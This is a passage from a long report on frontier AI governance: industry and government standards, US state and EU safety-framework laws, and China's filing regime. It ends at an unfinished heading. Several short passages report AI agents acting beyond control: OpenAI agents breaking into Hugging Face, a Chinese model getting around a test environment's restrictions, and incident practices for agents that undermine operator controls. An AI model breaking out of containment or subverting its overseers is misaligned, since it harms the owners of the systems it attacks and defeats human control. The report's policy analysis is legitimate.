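Developers exchange methods more quickly through the Frontier Model Forum than through ISO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but xAI is not among its six members. The Forum's *Publications* includes five technical reports from between April 2025 and February 2026, on topics including capability tests, safeguards and third-party assessments. An ISO committee on the default schedule might not have reached its first ballot in that time.

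The Forum also runs a private channel for members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In principle, this pools evidence in the way Bostrom and colleagues recommend for parties who could each release something harmful. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export law, which suggests that legal worries still limit the exchange. The Forum can spread a good method quickly, but members don't have to follow its reports. It is also badly placed to announce that a member's method is inadequate, because it is funded by the companies whose conduct it reports on.

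The government's counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) describes CAISI as mainly evaluating models and helping to write security guidelines, while another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, leads most of the government's formal standards work. CAISI can reach companies outside the Forum, and signed a testing agreement with one of them, xAI, in May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026).

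In February CAISI also announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Schlenoff reported in July that no consensus standard for agents existed yet. In October NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent undermines its operator's controls during training or testing. They include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before the agent resumes work and notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* credits the document to a NIST centre for "super intelligence" called CAISSI, which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

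NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May, so the practices took about five months. The agencies could move quickly because they didn't need anyone else's vote. For the same reason, a developer that dislikes the practices can more easily dismiss them as one government's opinion.

### Whether standards are too slow

Mohsen Seifi, a vice president of the standards body ASTM International, said that "AI is advancing faster than the standards infrastructure" needed to support it (2026). His point applies most strongly to tests. At the beginning of 2025, the best models solved roughly 60 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had solved 93 percent, according to Meserole's testimony. It was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common test of hacking ability. If a committee had started writing either test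 into a standard in early 2025, the test would have stopped distinguishing between strong models before the standard was published, even on the accelerated track.

NIST has tried to save time through its "zero drafts" project, in which it develops a text with public comments to an advanced stage before handing it to a committee. The Forum was commenting on an outline of the testing document in September 2025, and NIST was still writing the text in March 2026. By July, it had released drafts on testing and on documentation for public comment. The formal process, which includes ballots, has not yet begun.

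The usual reply is that a standard can fix what a company must achieve and leave the methods to a separate document that experts revise as often as necessary. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers at the July conference discussed how to write requirements abstract enough to last. For a frontier developer, the division might look like this:

| Requirement that could stay the same for years | Detail that would need regular revision |
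|---|---|
| Test for dangerous hacking skills before staff start using the model | The tasks that testers set |
| Try to bring out the model's full ability | The tools and computing power that testers give it |
| State how much harm would be unacceptable, and how likely it may be | The evidence for estimating likelihood |
| Repeat the assessment after a major change | The changes that count as major |

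The reply is convincing about the left-hand column. A company that had promised in 2023 to test its models before using them internally would have no reason to rewrite the promise today. Most of the planning problems that Ziosi and colleagues identify also belong in that column, including the choice of a common baseline. Slow procedures may even help, because a company can't easily persuade 30 countries to weaken a requirement just before a difficult release.

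Requirements that are abstract enough to last can end up resembling ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company can comply with a weak test of its own choosing. The tests determine how demanding the standard is, so who revises them matters more than how long the committee takes to write the requirements. The Forum has the expertise, but its members would be setting the tests for their own models. CAISI is a better candidate, because it tests models from several companies and can revise a guideline within months. INCITS could write the requirements and refer to CAISI's current methods by name, so that a new test would apply without another ballot. Developers would probably resist this, since they sit on the committee and would lose their vote on the tests, which affect them most.

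## European and US state laws on published safety frameworks

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that turn parts of companies' voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties, without waiting for the standards committees. A frontier developer must write down how it manages the most serious risks, follow what it has written, and report serious incidents to a public authority. The developer still decides most of what its framework contains.

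### How a company's own promise becomes binding

California's SB 53 is the simplest example. The text that AGORA reproduces lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, including the capabilities the developer regards as dangerous, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, which could include INCITS 594 once it is finished. The law requires developers to describe their approach to each topic but sets almost no minimum requirements for that approach.

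Suppose a company's framework states that before anyone uses a new model internally, staff will test whether it can help with biological weapons. If the company skips the test, the state's attorney general can sue, even though no statute mentions such a test. If the company had promised to test only before public release, skipping the test before internal use would be lawful.

A company may also weaken its promises, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to accept the justification, so a company that dropped a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would only have to explain the change publicly.

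The law's ban on misleading statements depends less on what the developer has promised. A developer must not make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that publicly denied a danger its tests had found could therefore break the law even if its framework did not mention publishing test results.

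SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law would protect someone in David Robinson's former job at OpenAI who reported such a danger to the state instead of resigning, but it would not let that person delay a release.

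### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It mainly regulates AI by its use, with strict rules for "high-risk" uses in areas such as education and the courts. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

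According to CSIS, the EU AI Act requires providers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act gives almost no detail about how to do any of this.

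Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a company writes a safety framework and defines in advance how much risk it will accept. It assesses each new model against those limits and reports the results to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. If the risk is unacceptable, the company holds the model back. The company sets the limits itself, but the AI Office sees its reasoning and can challenge it.

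Outside evaluation was hotly disputed. Industry representatives said that requiring it went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on reducing risk, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluators but excuses companies whose models resemble one already considered safe and companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could apply often while such evaluators remain scarce.

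Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, and the Commission takes the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance in another way and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Act binds Meta anyway, so by refusing it mainly gave up the easiest way of proving compliance.

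Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or order the provider to withdraw or recall it. It can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those in the American state laws, none of which lets an official take a model off the market. But providers do not need approval from any European authority before releasing a model.

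Regulators also need people who can use these powers. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that governing AI agents effectively requires deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments struggle to provide. If the AI Office cannot run demanding tests itself, it will have to rely on the companies' results.

### The missing European standards

The Code is supposed to be temporary. Under the AI Act, companies should eventually be able to follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, which is stronger protection than the Code offers.

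The committees missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the first set of standards. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which relied heavily on these standards, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The duties for frontier models went ahead because the Code could take the place of standards. A group of experts finished the Code in under a year, much faster than the committees, but only by making it voluntary for companies to sign.

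### How the American bills became disclosure laws

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters. According to CSIS, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". That objection also applies to SB 53, which covers only the largest models.

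After the veto, state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to a review by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. SB 53 takes several of its main elements from an expert report on frontier AI that the state published in June 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to the bill that July but removed it before the final version.

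New York made the same change by amending its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature had agreed to revise it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the text with one modelled on California's, which contains no duty to prevent unreasonable risk.

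Hochul had a point, because a developer can't tell from the phrase "unreasonable risk" which tests to run or what results would be unacceptable. But courts apply similarly open-ended wording in negligence cases, and New York could have left the details to the office that now oversees the law.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, kept one of the contested provisions. It requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Much of the technology industry also lobbied against the Illinois bill, but Anthropic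 and OpenAI did not.

### The four laws compared

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated individually | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Companies with the main duties | All providers of these models | Revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
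| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Evaluation, with exceptions, under the Code | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit |
| Enforcer | The Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
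| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the state laws have so much in common that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can therefore write one document for both states. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, Tam notes.

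The laws differ mostly in administration. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The requirement is not a licence, because the statement contains no test results and the office has no grounds under the law to reject a model as unsafe. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

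Developers pay for New York's office through a levy. The office can write rules that add reporting requirements, for example about what a company does after an incident. New York's law could therefore become more demanding without another vote in the legislature, though the office can't use this power to order better safeguards. Unlike the laws in California and Illinois, New York's has no special protection for whistleblowers.

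Illinois's auditors will check whether a company has complied with its own framework. A company can pass such an audit by carefully following a weak procedure, as it can with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but the audit should still catch broken promises that an attorney general would otherwise be unlikely to discover. According to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, Illinois's maximum penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general can seek them.

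The penalties in all three states are tiny compared with the companies' budgets. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The EU's maximum penalty for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. A lawsuit's effect on customers and investors may worry a developer more than an American fine, but that effect depends on public attention.

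The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the EU AI Act. That is true of the documents companies must produce, but much less true of the powers regulators hold. California requires disclosure, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds an audit, but a company that complied with all three laws could still release a model that every official involved considered dangerous.

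The US state laws are stronger on internal deployment, because California requires regular risk summaries and New York and Illinois have copied that requirement. The EU's duties mainly cover models on the European market, so a company may be able to use a powerful model internally for some time before those duties fully apply.

### What a company has to report

California's and New York's laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

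The threshold for a "critical safety incident", which must be reported, is also high. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model was subverting its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

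In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. No deaths or injuries are known, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the intrusion only if it met all the conditions for deception, which is doubtful. The EU's Code covers such a case much more clearly, because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline. The intrusion led the head of a leading company to call for slower development, and reporting laws should cover incidents like this even when nobody is hurt.

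Deadlines for reporting incidents vary by state. New York allows 72 hours from when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, and Illinois has the same limit, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California allows 15 days. Both California and New York require a company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Faster reports help officials warn potential victims, but they help less with stopping the model, because these laws don't give the offices receiving the reports the power to order a shutdown.

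The public learns little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only yearly, anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it. But there are so few frontier developers that even the totals may have to be vague to avoid identifying individual companies.

### Counting operations

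Whether any of these duties apply usually depends on how much computing a developer used in training. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses for each piece of text), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

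For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵

This amount of computing is more than twice the EU's threshold but only about a quarter of California's. The model is therefore subject to the systemic-risk duties in Europe but to none under the three state laws. To cross the American threshold in initial training alone, the developer would have to train the model on more than 83 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning and other training also count, so the developer could instead cross it by using more than three times the original amount of computing to improve the model afterwards.

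Thresholds like these go out of date. Lawmakers took the 10²⁶ figure from a 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and Epoch AI has projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Many of these will be far behind the best models of the time. The states' revenue test will exempt small companies from the main duties, but not a large company with an unremarkable model.

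Dangerous abilities take less computing to produce over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, well below the American threshold. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, and the thresholds don't count that computing. New York's first bill covered distilled models, probably because of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but the legislature dropped the provision. CSIS suggests that the provision would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

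Outsiders also can't easily tell which developers are over the compute threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so the true numbers were probably higher.

The EU can adjust its computing-power threshold, and make exceptions to it, more easily than the states can. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. California's yearly review of its definitions can only lead to recommendations to the legislature. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI maintain a definition based on dangerous capabilities instead of computing power, which would be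 closer to what the laws are meant to control. Computing power is still useful for identifying, before training, models that may need regulation, provided that an authority can correct the result later, as the Commission can.

### Early enforcement

Of the three state laws, only California's could be enforced before January 2027. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model misbehaving on its own. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

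The dispute shows that companies have an incentive to write vague promises, because the attorney general can easily prove that a company broke a precise one, but the company can argue about what a vague one meant. New York requires a framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", and its office could write rules about what that means. California's attorney general would have to persuade a court that a framework was too vague.

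The European AI Office has had the power to impose fines and evaluate models only since August. These powers will probably start to matter before the office fines anyone. Its requests for documents, and the changes companies make before a release to avoid a dispute, could affect more models than fines do, but both will be mostly hidden from outsiders.

### Whether a framework has to be adequate

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the central criticism that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. The group says that the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own commitments over the past two years, and that no external standard stopped them. It wants government to set binding standards, test models before release and have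 clear procedures for restricting dangerous ones.

The criticism is right about the American states. A company would satisfy SB 53 if it set a very high threshold for danger, explained it clearly and followed it. The criticism is less accurate about Europe, where the AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks and the Commission can find their measures insufficient. But the Act does not define how much reduction is enough, so its strength will depend on whether the AI Office is willing to tell a company that its limits are too loose.

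Supporters of disclosure laws argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they do and why, so that later laws can be based on better information. John Bailey's October report for AEI similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* also treats the disclosed information as a basis for future policy.

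This was a good argument in 2025, when any test written into a statute would soon have been obsolete. Disclosure also does little harm if the risks turn out to be smaller than feared, whereas a bad standard could keep useful models from the public for years.

But the laws produce weaker evidence than the argument requires. Companies' tests and risk levels still differ, so officials can't readily compare the results. The reporting rules probably miss incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. *Trust but Verify* itself recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. If every developer ran the same tests and reported the results in the same form, officials would have better evidence, and no one would have to decide yet what result is acceptable.

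Legislatures don't need years of evidence to set some minimum requirements. They could already require developers to test models before using them internally and to report the full results to the regulator, and decide the acceptable level of risk later. Waiting would add to delays that are already long. Illinois's framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, more than two years after California passed SB 53, and Congress could override the state laws before then.

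California has begun to move beyond disclosure. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Newsom convened experts in September 2026 to recommend stronger AI safety laws. According to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, the state published recommendations on 18 November that include safety and security standards for developers, continuing oversight and ways to respond to emergencies. This supports the view that disclosure can lead to stricter rules, though it is unclear how much the evidence gathered under SB 53 contributed. The recommendations came before the first yearly incident report was due.

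## China's filing requirement before public release

In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file its generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the service to the public. A company that complies with the American state laws or the EU's AI Act can release a frontier model without permission.

The rule comes from the *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other government bodies and which took effect that August. On paper, only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file. The rules don't define which services these are. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares China's system with Britain's,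 found that in practice regulators apply the requirement to every AI service open to the public.

### From self-assessment to a public list

The company first tests its own service and writes a report. It sends this to the CAC's local office with other documents, including its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for the people who label training data. Local officials then consult the company repeatedly and run tests. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this stage. If the local officials are satisfied with the file, it goes to the national office, which completes the filing and issues a number.

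The CAC publishes lists of filed services in batches, with names and purposes but no test results. Once a service is running, its provider must display the model's name and filing number, and report changes to the filed information within ten working days.

An app that only calls a model someone else has filed needs a lighter registration with the local office. A company that substantially retrains the model may have to file it as its own, but no published rule specifies how much retraining triggers this requirement, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a law firm's guide to the system.

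By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) puts the number of filed services at 64 in December 2023 and 302 a year later. These figures count services, so they don't show how many models or developers China has.

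Beijing has the most filed models of any city. Officials there said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Companies elsewhere may wait longer if their local office offers less help.

### The test in the national standard

The test comes from the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee published in February 2024. The standard is formally voluntary, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark companies have to meet in practice.

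| What the test examines | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content in answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | The model refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | The model refuses no more than 5 percent |

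People check one sample of the model's answers for unsafe content, and software checks another. At least 90 percent of the answers in each sample must pass. The company must also filter its training data, and must not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy".

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power or promoting violence or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

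The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others. Because the 90 percent requirement applies to the whole sample, a model can pass while failing badly on one risk. If 20 of 2,000 questions concern privacy, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and a model that got all ten wrong would lose only one percentage point.

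Even so, the standard sets a pass mark that companies can't choose for themselves, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor California's SB 53 does. Companies write their own test questions and must update them monthly, so the officials' tests are an important check on whether the questions are too easy. Developers also influenced the standard itself, since its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

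### What the filing leaves out

The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally, even to help build its successor, without filing anything. California, by contrast, requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

Lawyers disagree about whether a service sold to a fixed group of corporate customers counts as public, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026). A restricted release like that of Claude Mythos Preview might therefore not require a filing in China.

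For services that must file, the test is mostly about content. None of the 31 risks is specifically about help with biological weapons, hacking ability or escape from human control, although some questions about weapons could come under terrorism or national security. The test also examines a model's answers, which may not show what it can do. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a power station can pass, even if it could do so once someone removed its safeguards.

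Such abilities are no longer confined to American models. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A developer could comply fully with China's content test without checking for this behaviour.

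### Frontier risks in Chinese policy

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China's national AI safety frameworks, published in 2024 and 2025, both discuss loss of human control. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety and set up teams to manage risks. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, adopted in October 2025, directs the state to strengthen its monitoring and assessment of AI risks. None of these measures requires developers to pass a test for dangerous capabilities.

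Policy on AI agents has become more specific. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and called on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, warned about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July.

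Draft rules on research ethics, published in August 2025, could extend oversight to development before release. They would require a second review by experts for research on certain highly autonomous decision-making systems, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. This would close part of the gap left by the exemption for research. The emergency guidelines that followed in September 2025 still emphasize content. Their examples of incidents that may require an immediate report are serious violations of socialist core values and large data leaks.

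The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) contains the clearest call for a different test. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. The report had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, but it doesn't commit those companies to anything.

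*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that the existing duties to assess and monitor models could be extended to cover severe risks. This seems realistic, because regulators have already extended filing from recommendation algorithms to synthetic media and then to generative AI. Adding a hacking test to the existing procedure would be easier than creating a new regulator, but running the test well would be more difficult than adding it. Pi and colleagues already doubt whether officials can verify all the technical material they receive. A comprehensive AI law could settle who is responsible, but it had not been passed despite being on the government's legislative plan since 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

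Export rules may become a second form of control over the strongest models. On 16 October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of core technology for certain models, including those ranked among the world's top ten. The Commerce Ministry said one aim was to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register covered exports in advance while the proposal is under consultation. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, so the interim rule has not yet been much of an obstacle. The rule controls who receives the technology abroad and includes no test of whether a model is safe to use in China.

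### Whether the filing is a licence

In effect, China licenses public AI services. Pi and colleagues call the system "pre-market approval" and report that operating without a filing number is illegal. A company that fails to file can be fined and may have to cancel its launch or take down its service. In extreme cases, the people responsible face criminal charges.

A national enforcement campaign that began in April 2026 made unfiled models its first target. In the first stage, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Mondaq's guide, though the campaign covered many violations besides failure to file.

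The procedure gives the regulator the power of a licensing authority, but because it is labelled *beian*, a Chinese word that suggests mere record-keeping, applicants have fewer of the usual protections. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, an applicant for a formal licence is entitled to written reasons for a refusal and normally to a decision within 20 working days. If the regulator's local office keeps asking an AI company for changes, the company may never receive a refusal that it can challenge. The CAC also publishes the filings it completes but not those it turns down, so outsiders can't tell how often it rejects one.

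Pi and colleagues found that registering an app that uses a filed model involves no substantive approval beforehand, which makes it closer to an ordinary filing. Neither procedure licenses the company as a whole or its engineers, so a developer that can't launch one chatbot may still sell another and continue training the next model.

### Safety and political control

The stated aims of the 2023 measures are healthy development of the technology, national security, the public interest and the protection of citizens' rights, and development and security are meant to carry equal weight. Critics see the system as part of the government's wider control of information. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), an EFE news agency report, places the rules in that context.

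The standard is good evidence for the critics' view. Its list of risks begins with subversion of state power and includes "harming the national image", which is broad enough to cover accurate criticism of the government. Companies can't simply make their models avoid politics, because the questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model has to discuss these subjects without producing prohibited content.

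The same standard contains protections that people in a democracy might want, such as limits on the use of personal data and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. The system is meant to serve both political control and consumer protection. Neither purpose requires officials to find out whether a model could help with a catastrophic attack, which explains much of the gap in the test.

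On 6 December 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, reported on its inspections of filed and registered models and services. More than 60 percent of the companies inspected had problems with training data, and over 200 services had not complied with the national cybersecurity protection scheme, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). One leading developer had left the training of its data labellers entirely to suppliers, although the standard requires developers to organise and assess it. The ministry said most operators concentrated on stopping their models from producing unacceptable output. It described filing as an admission procedure and "not proof of safety", according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026).

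### Whether it has slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers made significant progress in closing the gap with their American rivals in summer 2026, three years after the rule took effect, even though a wait of two to four months could set them back when the leaders are only months apart. The Beijing developer Z.ai upgrades its GLM model every two months, according to UDN's *AI突圍！北京大模型雙星 全球暴紅*. It would struggle to keep that pace if every version needed a new two-month review.

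A likely explanation is that developers do most of the work once, when they first launch a service. By November 2025 DeepSeek had only two entries in the registers that Pi and colleagues studied, the first dated seven months before the release of the model that made it famous. The national standard requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update, but the regulator needn't be involved. This lets companies release updates faster but weakens oversight, since a new version may have dangerous abilities that the previous one lacked.

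Some local governments also pay companies that complete the process. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, which could make filing profitable for a small company.

Foreign companies have had more trouble. The CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules, and offering a foreign model directly to the Chinese public is rarely practical, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Apple completed the filing for its Apple Intelligence features on 8 July 2026, nearly two years after their American launch, UDN's *陸版蘋果AI上線 快了* reports. The Chinese version relies on models from Alibaba and Baidu. Filing may not account for the whole delay, but the system gives Chinese developers some protection from foreign competition at home.

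Nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without the rule, and American restrictions on chip exports make the comparison harder. But the evidence counts against the claim that any approval requirement before release must cripple an industry. It is less relevant to approval based on dangerous capabilities, because tests for these can take much longer than checking 1,000 answers, and a serious regulator would have to repeat them for each major version.

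## US government control of model releases in 2026

Unlike China, the United States has no law that requires companies to seek approval before releasing an AI model. In summer 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless kept Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models from the general public for about two to three weeks each. It sent Anthropic a binding export-control letter and made an informal request to OpenAI, both within a month of an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of models.

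### The executive order of 2 June

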